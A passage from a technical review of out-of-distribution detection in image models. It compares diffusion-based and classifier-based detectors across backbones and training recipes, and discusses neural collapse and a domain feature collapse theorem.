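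The mistake matters most for MSMA, whose average of 0.928 is the highest among the diffusion-based methods in GEPC's table. MSMA's average comes from separate models, each trained for its own reference, while GEPC's 0.908 comes from one reused face model. The table presents both as results on the same face model, which makes GEPC look weaker by comparison than it is. The later paper reimplemented MSMA on a single face model and got an average of 0.876 over the same nine pairings.

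DiffPath's main result is an average of 0.931 over the full twelve pairings, with one face model for all the references. MSMA averages 0.945, but it uses a separate model for each reference.

### Comparing model families on equal terms

Published results are hard to compare because papers differ in the model, the noise levels and the amount of computation. In May 2026, Rouzoumka and colleagues proposed the Mutualized Backbone-Equated protocol to remove these differences. Every detector gets the same source, image preparation, data splits and noise levels, and the team counts how many times each one runs the network per image.

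Of the two model families, improved-diffusion has numbered noise steps and EDM takes a continuous noise strength. To match them, the protocol converts both to

λ = log(a²/b²),

where a is the factor multiplying the clean image and b the factor multiplying the noise. A large λ means little noise. For improved-diffusion, the protocol picks the numbered step whose λ is closest to the desired value and removes duplicates. For EDM, it sets the noise relative to the image at b/a = e^(−λ/2). At λ = 5, for example, this ratio is 0.08. The families also differ in what they predict. Improved-diffusion predicts the noise and EDM the clean image, but either can be calculated from the other. When the team deliberately mismatched the levels, detection scores drifted, and large mismatches could lower the AUROC.

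The main experiment uses models trained on CIFAR-10, and a second repeats it with models trained on CelebA. Both use DiffPath's twelve pairings. Each cell below gives the average AUROC for the CIFAR-10 models, then for the CelebA models.

| Detector | Network runs per image | Improved-diffusion | EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 → 0.881 | 0.796 → 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 → 0.829 | 0.792 → 0.776 |
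| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 → 0.581 | 0.559 → 0.575 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 → 0.749 | 0.774 → 0.745 |
| Snapshot, decoder only | 1 | 0.886 → 0.907 | 0.919 → 0.914 |
| Snapshots, encoder and decoder | 1 | 0.887 → 0.908 | 0.916 → 0.928 |

With improved-diffusion, every detector does better on the face model, and GEPC gains the most. With EDM, two of the six averages rise and four fall, and none of the six changes by more than 0.029.

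GEPC's large gain on improved-diffusion comes entirely from the six pairings with faces, where its average rises from 0.630 to 0.949 when the source changes from CIFAR-10 to CelebA. On the six pairings without faces, the same change lowers the average from 0.602 to 0.549. Benchmark composition has the same effect in DiffPath's ablation.

The pairing that stood out there, CIFAR-10 as the reference with CelebA as the outliers, gives the clearest view of how source and model family interact:

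| Detector | Improved-diffusion, CIFAR-10 source | Improved-diffusion, CelebA source | EDM, CIFAR-10 source | EDM, CelebA source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSMA | 0.438 | 0.859 | 0.490 | 0.278 |
| DiffPath | 0.371 | 0.641 | 0.316 | 0.350 |
| GEPC | 0.487 | 0.975 | 0.317 | 0.545 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.527 | 0.201 | 0.586 | 0.242 |
| Snapshots, encoder and decoder | 0.524 | 0.907 | 0.468 | 0.957 |

Training on CIFAR-10 leaves every detector near or below chance in both families. Training on the faces helps MSMA, DiffPath and GEPC a lot with improved-diffusion. With EDM, it leaves DiffPath and GEPC far behind their improved-diffusion results and makes MSMA worse. So training on the outliers isn't enough for these three detectors. The experiment can't show which difference between the families is responsible, because they differ in several ways and there is only one model per source and family.

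DDPM-OOD shows the opposite result in both families, as expected from a one-sided score that treats only large reconstruction errors as a sign of an outlier. A model trained on faces reconstructs faces well, so faces score as more normal than the CIFAR-10 images that are supposed to be the reference.

#### Reimplementation changes the results too

Rouzoumka and colleagues adapted the detectors' original code to fit one protocol, and the adapted versions can behave quite differently from the originals. GEPC averaged 0.908 on nine pairings in its own paper, but it averages 0.757 on the same nine in the protocol with a face-trained improved-diffusion model. Its score on one of these pairings, SVHN against CIFAR-10, drops from 0.880 to 0.516. The adapted GEPC uses half as many network runs and combines several measures of consistency.

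The adapted DiffPath reduces the predicted noise at each level to a single number before computing its six statistics, so it loses some of the signs that the original keeps. Its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA on a face model is 0.641, compared with 0.897 in the original paper.

Some discrepancies are larger still. With a CIFAR-10 model and CIFAR-10 as the reference, Heng and colleagues report 1.00 for MSMA against CelebA, while the protocol gives 0.438. Both papers also tested DiffPath with the public ImageNet model at 64 pixels, using a 200-class ImageNet reference against SSB-hard and NINCO. The original paper's average over the two datasets is 0.845, and the protocol's is 0.546.

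These gaps are bigger than most effects of changing the source. The protocol is still useful for comparing sources because each adapted detector stays the same when the source changes. However, its ranking of methods applies to the adapted versions and leaves out SCOPED and EigenScore, for which the team couldn't obtain suitable reruns.

### Why the feature snapshots stayed ahead

The snapshot detector, Canonical Feature Snapshots (CFS), uses the network's intermediate outputs rather than its final prediction. Most of these diffusion models are U-Nets, in which an encoder shrinks the image in stages and a decoder enlarges it again. CFS adds a little noise (λ = 5) to the image, runs the network once, and records the output of one block deep in the encoder and one late in the decoder. Each output consists of many channels, each a small map of the image. CFS computes the mean and standard deviation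 of every channel and measures how far they are from their usual values on reference images.

It chooses the blocks using only reference images. A good block's output varies a lot from one image to another but little when the same image gets different random noise. On improved-diffusion, the chosen pair of blocks averaged 0.886, compared with 0.895 for the best available pair.

CFS has the highest average for both sources and both families, which is why Rouzoumka and colleagues argue that where one reads the network matters more than how one processes its output. In their ablations, replacing the simple scoring rule with a nearest-neighbour one raised the average to 0.910 on improved-diffusion and 0.950 on EDM, so the result doesn't depend on a specially chosen rule. A reference sample of 100 images worked about as well as the full set, but with heavy noise the same detector performed at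 chance.

They also tried U-ViT, a transformer-based diffusion model, trained on CIFAR-10. Reading a late block gave an average of 0.891, while the final reconstruction error gave 0.778 with the same noise and a single network run.

However, this comparison changes both where the detector reads the network and how much information it keeps. The late block supplies 1,024 numbers per image (a mean and a standard deviation for each of 512 channels), while the reconstruction error supplies one. MSMA similarly reduces the output to ten numbers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from keeping more information, regardless of where it is read. Testing a detector that keeps a similar number of local statistics from the predicted noise would separate the two explanations.

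The team's theoretical check has a similar limitation. It measures how far the outliers' average features lie from the reference averages, relative to the reference variance. This distance closely tracks the AUROC (rank correlations of 0.923 and 0.938), but calculating it requires the outliers, and it measures nearly the same separation as the AUROC. The check supports the choice of scoring rule more than it explains why the features carry over to new data.

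The lead is also less consistent than the averages suggest. In the strictest cross-backbone setting, where a face-trained model is tested on the six pairings without faces, it holds for only one of the two model families. With the improved-diffusion model, DiffPath averages 0.842, CFS 0.835 and MSMA 0.821. With the EDM model, CFS is clearly ahead, at 0.880 against DiffPath's 0.810.

The hardest cases remain hard even when the diffusion model is trained on the reference data. Rouzoumka and colleagues used the public ImageNet model with ImageNet-1K as the reference, so the source and reference were nominally the same. The decoder-only version of CFS scored 0.908 against Textures, but 0.661 against NINCO and 0.534 against SSB-hard. MSMA and DiffPath did worse on all three.

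The same ImageNet model gives CFS its highest average on the small-image benchmark, 0.962, compared with 0.935 for a face model. This comparison falls outside the protocol. The AUROC is 0.994 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA and 0.996 against Textures, close to the 0.999 that DiffPath reached on these pairings through the resizing artefact. The dataset name CelebA32 suggests that the team shrank the faces to 32 pixels first, which would avoid the artefact for that pairing. The paper doesn't describe how the team resized the images for this model, so the result needs a check with both datasets blurred equally before it counts as evidence that ImageNet is the better source.

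## Why scores on classifier features depend on the classifier's training

Changing a diffusion model's source data or model family can change a detector's AUROC by several tenths. Detectors that use classifiers are similarly sensitive to the training recipe, even when every classifier is trained on the same images, because the recipe also shapes the features and logits the detectors use.

### What three kinds of detector assume

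A classifier computes the logit of class k as z_k = w_k · h + b_k, where h is the vector of penultimate-layer features and w_k and b_k are learned parameters.

#### Softmax confidence and energy

The softmax detector's score is one minus the largest softmax probability:

1 − max_k p_k, with p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The energy detector, as *SABRE* (2026) summarises it, replaces the largest probability with the log-sum-exp of the logits. With a minus sign, so that higher means more outlying, it is

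E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k).

The softmax detector relies on the largest logit exceeding the others by a wider gap on reference images than on outliers. With ordinary labels, a classifier can always lower its loss on a correctly classified image by widening this gap. With label smoothing, a common way to improve accuracy, widening the gap beyond a certain point raises the loss. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the right class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and shares the remaining 0.1 equally among the other classes. With 1,000 classes, the loss is then lowest at a gap of log(0.9 / (0.1/999)) ≈ 9.1.

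Suppose that the losing logits are all equal and that the gaps follow these normal distributions:

| Classifier | Gap on reference images | Gap on outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | mean 12, s.d. 2 | mean 8, s.d. 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| Smoothed labels | mean 9, s.d. 1 | mean 8, s.d. 1 | 0.76 | 74% |

The two classifiers can be equally accurate, since accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, but the second accepts twice as many outliers.

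The energy detector also depends on the overall level of the logits, which the usual training loss doesn't determine. Adding the same vector v to every w_k raises all the logits of an image by v · h but leaves every probability unchanged. For example, a reference image with logits (6, 0, 0) has energy −6.0, and an outlier with logits (3, 1, 1) has energy −3.2, so the outlier correctly ranks as more outlying. If v · h is 0 on the reference image and 4 on the outlier, adding v changes the outlier's logits to (7, 5, 5) and its energy to −7.2, which makes it look more normal than the reference image. The softmax detector's scores stay the same, because the largest probabilities are still 0.995 and 0.787. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages such shifts, so their size depends on the training recipe.

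#### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μ_k of each reference class and one covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. Its detection score is the distance to the nearest class:

min_k MD_k(h), with MD_k(h) = (h − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_k).

Σ⁻¹ divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance of the reference features in that direction. Using one matrix for all classes assumes that every class has the same spread.

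Suppose the features have only one dimension, and two equally large classes, A and B, both have a standard deviation of 1. An outlier 5 units from A's mean gets a detection score of 5²/1 = 25, while reference images average 1. On another backbone, A's standard deviation is still 1, but B's is 7. The shared variance is then (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the same outlier gets 25/25 = 1, which equals the reference average, even though it is still five of A's standard deviations from A's mean.

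*Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces failures of this kind to the lengths of the feature vectors, which can vary strongly within and between classes. If B's features are seven times as long as A's, B's spread can be seven times as large even though the directions vary equally in both classes. Suppose A's features have length 10, B's have length 70, and the deviations are at right angles to the class mean. Scaling every feature vector to length 1 then gives both classes a standard deviation of about 0.1 and the outlier a detection score of roughly 20.

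#### Activation clipping

ReAct puts a ceiling c on every feature before computing the logits and the energy:

h′_i = min(h_i, c).

ReAct clips features at a ceiling, usually a percentile of their values on reference data. It relies on a pattern that Krumpl and colleagues describe for a conventionally trained ResNet-50, in which average activations are nearly constant across units on reference images, but lower and more variable on outliers. A few very high activations can give an outlier a large logit, and clipping them removes most of that increase.

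Imagine backbones with four features, where the winning logit is simply their sum. A higher logit means more normal.

| Backbone | Image | Features | Logit | Logit with c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | reference | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 8 |
| Even | outlier | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 | 2 |
| Sparse | reference | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| Sparse | outlier | (2, 2, 1, 1) | 6 | 6 |

Clipping corrects the order on the even backbone but reverses a correct order on the sparse backbone, where each reference image activates only one unit strongly.

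Taking the ceiling from the sparse backbone's own reference data doesn't make clipping useful either. Three quarters of the reference activations are zero, so the 70th percentile is zero, and clipping there gives every image the same score. The 80th percentile and above are 8, and a ceiling of 8 clips nothing, so ReAct performs exactly as well as the energy detector does without clipping.

### One architecture, 56 training recipes

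Krumpl and colleagues tested how often training breaks these assumptions. Their collection includes a baseline ResNet-50, 15 networks from adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, and 22 trained with data augmentation. Seven more used contrastive or self-supervised methods, ten used modern recipes that combine several improvements, and one has random, frozen spatial filters. All were trained only on ImageNet-1K, so their training data did not include the outlier classes under another label.

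Of the eight outlier sets, two are near (SSB-hard and NINCO), three are far (iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O), and two are what the team calls extreme (MNIST and Fashion-MNIST). The eighth contains synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures. The table gives averages over all 21 detectors and all eight sets for some of the networks.

| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet-1K | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
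|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.2% | 0.891 | 42.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.897 | 40.8% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 0.841 | 52.9% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.797 | 58.9% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 0.867 | 55.1% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 0.757 | 69.1% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.743 | 62.9% |
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.6% | 0.706 | 73.2% |

AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image, whereas MixUp blends two different images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing and other techniques. It produced the most accurate of the 56 networks and the one with the second-lowest average AUROC.

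#### Which detectors degraded

The averages conceal large differences between detectors. Krumpl and colleagues followed two of them through four networks, with iNaturalist's plants and animals as the outliers:

| Training | FPR95, largest logit | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct accepts about half as many outliers as the largest logit does on the baseline, but more than the largest logit does on TorchVision 2. SCALE, which rescales activations instead of clipping them as ReAct does, also lost much of its performance on the more accurate networks.

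AUROC fell much less for GRAM, which compares statistics of the features in several layers with their usual values, and for fDBD, which uses distances from the classifier's decision boundaries. Averaged over the networks, GRAM's AUROC was 0.017 below its value on the baseline, and fDBD's was 0.022 below. Krumpl and colleagues call such detectors generalists and contrast them with specialists like ReAct and SCALE, which depend on the activation patterns that conventional training produces.

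SCALE nevertheless has the best average rank over the 56 networks, at 5.15 out of 21, compared with 6.54 for GRAM. Half of the networks have an average AUROC of at least 0.87, close to the baseline's, and a specialist can do well on most of those. GRAM might well have ranked first in a collection with more modern recipes.

The team split the variance in AUROC into its sources to measure how much comes from such matches between network and detector. The group of outliers accounted for 34%, the network alone for 10% and the detector alone for 7%. The interaction between network and detector accounted for 21%, more than their separate effects combined. The interaction's share rose to about a third when the team excluded the near outliers, on which nearly all detectors struggle.

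#### How training changed the features

Measurements of the penultimate layer help explain the pattern. Going from the baseline to TorchVision 2 reduced the total variance of the features to about a quarter and their average length to about a third, and raised the share of activations close to zero roughly a hundredfold. These changes make the features more like those of the sparse backbone in the example above, though real features are far less extreme.

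Krumpl and colleagues describe the change as a progressive compression of the feature space. The variance and lengths of the features fit this description, but their effective number of dimensions does not. It fell with MixUp but was about twice the baseline with TorchVision 2, where the features became shorter and sparser without occupying fewer directions. Shorter, sparser features should harm detectors that depend on large activations more than those that use distances or statistics, and they did.

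The study covers a single architecture in depth. A smaller check on four vision transformers (ViTs), which process an image as a sequence of patches, gave a similar split. Distance-based and statistical detectors were fairly stable, and activation-shaping detectors did much worse. Four networks are too few to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training recipes.

### Accuracy as a guide to detection

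A popular shortcut was to choose the most accurate classifier. Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that more accurate classifiers were also better at recognising unknown classes, and later comparisons across many architectures gave the same result. Krumpl and colleagues point out that these comparisons changed the network's architecture and size along with its accuracy, and tested few detectors.

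With the architecture fixed, detection improved with accuracy only up to the baseline's 76.2%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 in that range, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all 56 networks.

The value of −0.08 understates the decline because it pools the results of all detectors and outlier groups, whose differences hide much of the network's effect. Across the 27 networks that are at least as accurate as the baseline, the rank correlation between accuracy and the published average AUROC, taken over detectors and outlier groups, is about −0.58.

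Accuracy itself probably does not lower detection performance. AugMix and MixUp have nearly the same accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.056. The timm recipes A2 and A1h also have similar accuracy, but their AUROCs differ by 0.110. The rising part of the curve is also weak evidence that accuracy affects detection, because it consists mainly of adversarially trained networks, in which stronger attacks during training lowered both accuracy and detection. A network trained only on ImageNet images with altered textures reached 60.2% accuracy, yet its average AUROC was 0.847, well above that of TorchVision 2.

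#### Misclassified reference images

Accuracy has one direct effect on detectors that use softmax confidence, because the classifier tends to be less confident about the reference images it gets wrong. On average over the 56 networks, the softmax detector separated outliers from correctly classified reference images with an AUROC of 0.907, but from misclassified ones with only 0.677. The corresponding AUROCs were 0.891 and 0.840 for a detector based on nearest neighbours among the reference features, and 0.897 in both cases for GRAM.

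The AUROC over all reference images is the average of the two values, weighted by accuracy. If the two values stay fixed, raising accuracy from 55% to 76% adds 0.21 × 0.23 ≈ 0.05 to the softmax detector's AUROC. Going from 76% to 81% adds only about 0.01, which is much smaller than the losses that some of the accurate recipes cause. For GRAM, the same calculation gives no gain.

### Mahalanobis distance across foundation models

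*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) applies the Mahalanobis detector to more than twenty vision transformers with different sizes and training histories. It uses ImageNet-1K as the reference throughout and fits the means and covariance separately for each backbone. The outliers come from NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, OpenImage-O and Textures.

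They also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all reference features together:

min_k [MD_k(h) − MD_0(h)].

Deviations that make an image unusual for the whole collection contribute to both terms and largely cancel, leaving mostly the information that separates one class from another.

| Backbone | Training data | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, relative |
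|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, base size | ImageNet-1K | 45.7% | 44.9% |
| ViT, base size | ImageNet-21K | 53.2% | 39.8% |
| ViT, base size | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 35.7% | 37.6% |
| ViT, large | ImageNet-21K, then 1K | 25.3% | 26.9% |
| EVA02 | ImageNet-21K (fine-tuning) | 56.5% | 36.7% |
| DINOv2 | Large unlabelled collection | 33.8% | 41.4% |

The three base-size ViTs have the same architecture, yet the same detector accepts from 36% to 53% of the outliers, depending on the backbone. The relative distance helps most on backbones that were not fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, but it makes detection clearly worse with DINOv2, so neither version of the distance is a safe default for an unfamiliar backbone.

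Some of the advantage of ImageNet-21K training may arise because SSB-hard's outliers come from that collection. This can't explain all of it, because on NINCO alone the Mahalanobis detector accepts 55.7% of outliers with the first ViT in the table and 40.5% with the third.

Accuracy is again a poor guide to detection performance. *Mahalanobis++* reports an FPR95 of 58.2% on NINCO for a SwinV2 transformer with 87.1% accuracy, against 31.3% for a ViT with 84.5%. The ViT appears to be the same network as the third in the table, for which Janiak and colleagues report 40.5% on NINCO and an accuracy of 78.5%. The difference in accuracy suggests the two teams prepared the images differently or used different versions of the network. If so, differences of a few percentage points between published results are weak evidence about the backbones.

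#### A two-term summary of the reference features

Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the reference features that would predict these differences without any outliers. They combined two measurements.

The local dimension estimates how many directions the features occupy around a typical reference image. Let r_j be the distance to the j-th nearest neighbour. The estimate is

local dimension = −[(1/k) Σ_j log(r_j / r_k)]⁻¹, with j from 1 to k and k = 50,

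averaged over the images. The formula works because, in a D-dimensional region of even density, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^D. Then r_j/r_k is about (j/k)^(1/D), and the average of its logarithm is about −1/D.

The spectral slope describes how unevenly the classes spread around their means across directions. The team sorted the variances of the within-class scatter from largest to smallest and fitted a straight line to their logarithms. With 768 features and a slope of −0.01, the smallest variance on the line is about 1/2,000 of the largest. The Mahalanobis distance divides squared deviations by these variances, so it gives deviations in the direction of smallest variance about 2,000 times as much weight as those in the direction of largest variance. With a slope of −0.005, the ratio is about 46.

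The summary is the local dimension multiplied by the size of the slope. Detection tends to be better on backbones where this product is lower. Janiak and colleagues say that the product "strongly predicts" performance and support this with a scatter plot, but they give no correlation coefficient in the text. A coefficient of about 0.54 elsewhere in the paper measures how well a related formula tracks the variability of the detection score on reference data, not how well anything predicts outlier detection.

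The paper's explanation also fits poorly with the result. It describes a trade-off in which features with a low local dimension need compact classes, which the paper associates with a steep slope, while features with a high local dimension allow looser classes. A backbone would then need a high local dimension or a steep slope, so a very low product of the two should be a bad sign, but the measured relationship is the opposite.

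A more practical test is whether the product helps choose a setting. Janiak and colleagues divided each feature vector by its length raised to a power β, where β = 0 leaves the features unchanged and β = 1 gives them all length 1. They computed the product for a range of β values and picked the β at the most pronounced turning point. That point can be a maximum or a minimum, depending on the backbone, so a lower product isn't reliably better within a single backbone.

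Over twelve backbones, the chosen β gave an average FPR95 of 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for β = 1 and 37.2% for β = 0. The conference slides for *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* report that the gain over β = 1 was 1.2 percentage points on near outliers and 0.4 on far ones. On the large EVA02 model, the chosen β did worse than either fixed value. The summary is therefore useful for fine-tuning, but these gains are much smaller than the 31-point gap between the best and worst backbones.

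### Neural collapse

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, offers a different explanation, based on how tightly a classifier packs its classes. *Neural collapse* is the tendency of a well-trained classifier's last-layer features to approach a simple, symmetrical arrangement with four characteristics:

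- The features of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. With three classes, the angles are 120 degrees.
- The weight vector w_k of each class points in the same direction as the mean of that class.
- The classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

Collapse can occur to different degrees. One of the study's measures of it divides the variation within classes by the variation between classes, so the ratio is zero when every feature vector equals its class mean.

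Under full collapse, several kinds of detector use nearly the same information. Measure features from the overall mean, leave out the biases, and let w_k = c μ_k for some positive constant c. Then

‖h − μ_k‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖μ_k‖² − 2z_k/c.

All the class means have the same length, so the distance to a class mean depends only on the logit and on the length of h. The angle between h and μ_k depends on the same two numbers. A detector that compares features with class means then has an accurate description of the reference data to work with. Without collapse, a class mean says less about where the class lies, and a detector may do better to model the directions in which the reference features spread. (Outliers can also land on the class means, in which case the features may lack the information needed to detect them.)

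#### Which detectors won on which backbone

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 detectors on two backbones, a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a ViT. They used each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet in turn as both source and reference. Outliers came from six sets, including SVHN, Places365 and Textures. They sorted these sets into near, mid and far by distance from the reference in the features of CLIP, a network trained on images and captions.

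They compared outliers only with correctly classified reference images, so spotting ordinary errors didn't raise a detector's score. Their main measure, AUGRC, summarises the risk of accepting a wrong prediction as the detector accepts more images. They identified groups of detectors that were not significantly different from the best, rather than a single winner.

| Outliers | Frequent winners on VGG-13 | Frequent winners on the ViT |
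|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, largest logit | No consistent family |
| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, Residual, ViM |

CTM measures the angle between an image's features and the class means, and NNGuide combines confidence with nearest neighbours. Most of the methods that perform best on the ViT use the part of a feature vector that lies outside the usual directions of the reference data. The Mahalanobis distance does not often perform best on either backbone.

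The study links this contrast to collapse. VGG-13's features are close to collapsed, while the ViT's retain more of the variation learned in pretraining. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 from scratch and fine-tuned the ViT from pretrained weights, so the different winners could come from the pretraining, the architecture or both.

#### How well collapse explains the rankings

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier provide more direct evidence by comparing many training configurations. For each pair, they measured how much the collapse metrics differed and how much the detector rankings differed. The correlation between these two differences was 0.59 for the ViT and 0.64, 0.68 and 0.31 for three ways of training VGG-13. Networks with similar collapse metrics thus tend to have similar detector rankings, although much less consistently with the third training method. As the researchers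 acknowledge, the correlation doesn't show that collapse causes the rankings.

An intervention on the features provides some causal evidence that their geometry matters. Discarding the directions in which the reference features vary least, while leaving the backbone and detectors unchanged, improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons on convolutional networks. The detector was still not in the top-performing group.

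The detector-selection rule that carried over from VGG-13 to ResNet-18 is another test, since its main inputs are the collapse metrics. The study evaluates the rule by the gap in AUGRC between the best detector on its shortlist and the best one available. On near outliers, the gap is 1.02 for the rule and 2.07 for always using CTM. On far outliers, the gaps are 0.39 and 2.40. Removing the name of the training dataset from the input made little difference, so most of the predictive information comes from the collapse metrics.

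The fitted rule only partly matches the study's summary, which names detectors based on class means and those based on decision boundaries as the ones that benefit from collapse. In the rule, tight collapse and close alignment between weights and class means favour CTM, which uses class means. But fDBD, which uses decision boundaries, does best in the opposite conditions. The metrics still seem useful for choosing a detector.

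### What "generalises across architectures" can mean

Papers that introduce new detectors often report results on several backbones. *TriScore* (2026), for instance, compares its detector with 15 others on two convolutional networks and two transformers to test how stable it is across architectures. Interpreting such results requires knowing what the researchers refitted for each backbone.

Researchers must compute new reference statistics for each backbone, but they can reuse settings such as ReAct's ceiling or choose new ones. In the four-feature example, reusing the even backbone's ceiling of 2 on the sparse backbone reverses the ranking. A new ceiling of 8 gives the right order, but only because it is too high to clip any feature. A paper that reported the second result could truthfully say that ReAct works on both backbones, even though it has no effect on the sparse one.

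Eight of the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues tested had settings to choose, and the team searched for new values because the defaults suit conventionally trained networks. For ReAct's ceiling, they tried six percentiles from the 70th to the 99th, so an outdated ceiling alone doesn't explain its collapse on TorchVision 2. However, the search used outliers as well as reference data. A user may not have outliers, and tuning on them can make a detector look better than it is. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) warns that a detector fitted to one outlier dataset may learn to recognise that dataset instead of novelty in general. GRAM had no settings in the search, so this tuning can't explain its stability.

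Janiak and colleagues searched values of β from −2 to 2 and found that the best value varies widely between backbones and outlier sets. Their detector has a stronger claim to generality with one fixed β than with a new β for each backbone, even when changing β gives lower error. The rule for choosing β uses only reference data, so someone without outliers can also apply it to a new backbone.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tuned their detectors on reference data alone, and they applied the rule learned on VGG-13 to ResNet-18 without retraining it. But they rescaled each collapse metric using its mean and standard deviation over their whole pool of ResNet-18 networks. Someone with a single network of a new architecture would need to train or collect others before applying the rule in the same way.

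## Information that the backbone has discarded

Refitting a detector for a new backbone helps only if the backbone's features differ between reference inputs and outliers. Suppose a network maps a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog to the same feature vector. A detector that uses only this vector gives both photographs the same score, however one refits its means, covariance or threshold.

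The same limit applies to whole datasets. Let δ be the largest difference, over all regions of feature space, between the fraction of outliers and the fraction of reference data that fall in the region. No detector that uses only these features can have an AUROC above ½ + δ − δ²/2. This limit is 0.5 when δ = 0 and 0.595 when δ = 0.1.

If a detector is miscalibrated, the backbone has kept the information that separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, but the detector scores them wrongly. GEPC's inverted ranking of CIFAR-10 and SVHN was a miscalibration, because fitting a density to the reference values corrected it without changing the network. An AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore good evidence that the features contain the information. An AUROC near 0.5 could mean either that the backbone has discarded the information or that the detector is miscalibrated.

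A probe can help show whether the backbone has discarded the difference between reference inputs and outliers. It is a simple classifier trained on the features of known examples of both. If it separates new examples, the features contain the difference. A probe can't replace the detector, because it needs labelled outliers and may work only for outliers like those it was trained on.

### How training can remove a coordinate

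Take inputs with two coordinates. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 and equals the label y. The second, x₂, might be the tint of a microscope slide, and it varies slightly around zero regardless of the label. The network computes one feature, z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, and multiplies it by a weight w to get the logit. Training minimises

E log(1 + exp(−y w z)) + (λ/2)(w² + a₁² + a₂²),

where the second term penalises large weights. Using x₂ increases the penalty and adds noise to the logit, which raises the average loss because the loss curve is convex. The best value of a₂ is therefore zero. An outlier at (1, 50) then has the same feature as a reference input at (1, 0), and no refitting can separate them.

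This result requires something that pushes a₂ towards zero. If x₂ were exactly zero throughout training and there were no penalty, a₂ would have no effect on the loss and would keep its random starting value. With a₂ = 0.3, the outlier would be 15 units from the reference input. A network can therefore preserve a difference between inputs even if doing so did not reduce its training loss.

### The domain feature collapse theorem

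Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, make a similar argument for networks in general. They use mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when the two are independent. Their theorem has four premises:

- An input x consists of domain features x_d, such as the look of an X-ray, and class features x_y, and the two are independent.
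- All training inputs come from one domain, and x_y alone determines the label y.
- The representation z is a deterministic function of x that keeps everything x reveals about y.
- Among such representations, training finds one that minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y), known as the information bottleneck loss.

The conclusion is that I(x_d; z) = 0.

The proof starts from the fact that x determines z, so I(x; z) equals the entropy H(z), the total information in z. The third premise fixes I(z; y) at H(y), so training can lower the loss only by lowering H(z), which can't fall below H(y). At that minimum, the label determines z. The label depends only on x_y, which is independent of x_d, so z carries no information about x_d.

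The last premise is strong, because the ideal representation in the proof has a single value for each class and so discards every difference between images of the same class, as well as the domain features. Ordinary classifiers tend towards this through neural collapse, but they don't minimise the bottleneck loss and rarely compress their features this far. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not happen in practice.

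The theorem also doesn't establish whether outliers can be detected, because it measures information over the *training* data and doesn't cover what the network does with other domains. Suppose x₂ stays between −1 and 1 in training and the network computes z = x₁ + max(0, x₂ − 1). On training data, z equals the label, so this network satisfies the theorem and z contains no information about x₂. But the outlier at (1, 50) gets z = 50 and is easy to detect.

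### What trained networks retain

Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to cover partial compression. For an equal mix of images from inside and outside the domain, any classifier that reads z has an error rate e that satisfies

H_b(e) ≥ 1 − I(d; z),

where d records whether the image comes from inside the domain, and H_b(e) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability e. An error rate of 5% therefore proves that z holds at least 0.71 of the one bit needed. A high error rate proves nothing about how much information z lacks, because another classifier might read it better. The team accordingly states that its experiments don't show zero information.

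Those experiments cover 11 narrow datasets, including satellite images, food and tissue samples. The team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on about two thirds of each dataset's classes. The remaining classes served as in-domain outliers, and eight unrelated collections, such as MNIST, SVHN and chest X-rays, served as out-of-domain outliers. FPR95 is reversed here and means the share of reference images that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of outliers. The team treats a dataset of rock photographs as an exception and leaves it out of the averages.

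| Detector | In-domain, average | Out-of-domain, average | Out-of-domain, colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 65.3% | 41.4% | 70.7% |
| Largest softmax probability | 61.8% | 38.9% | 53.0% |
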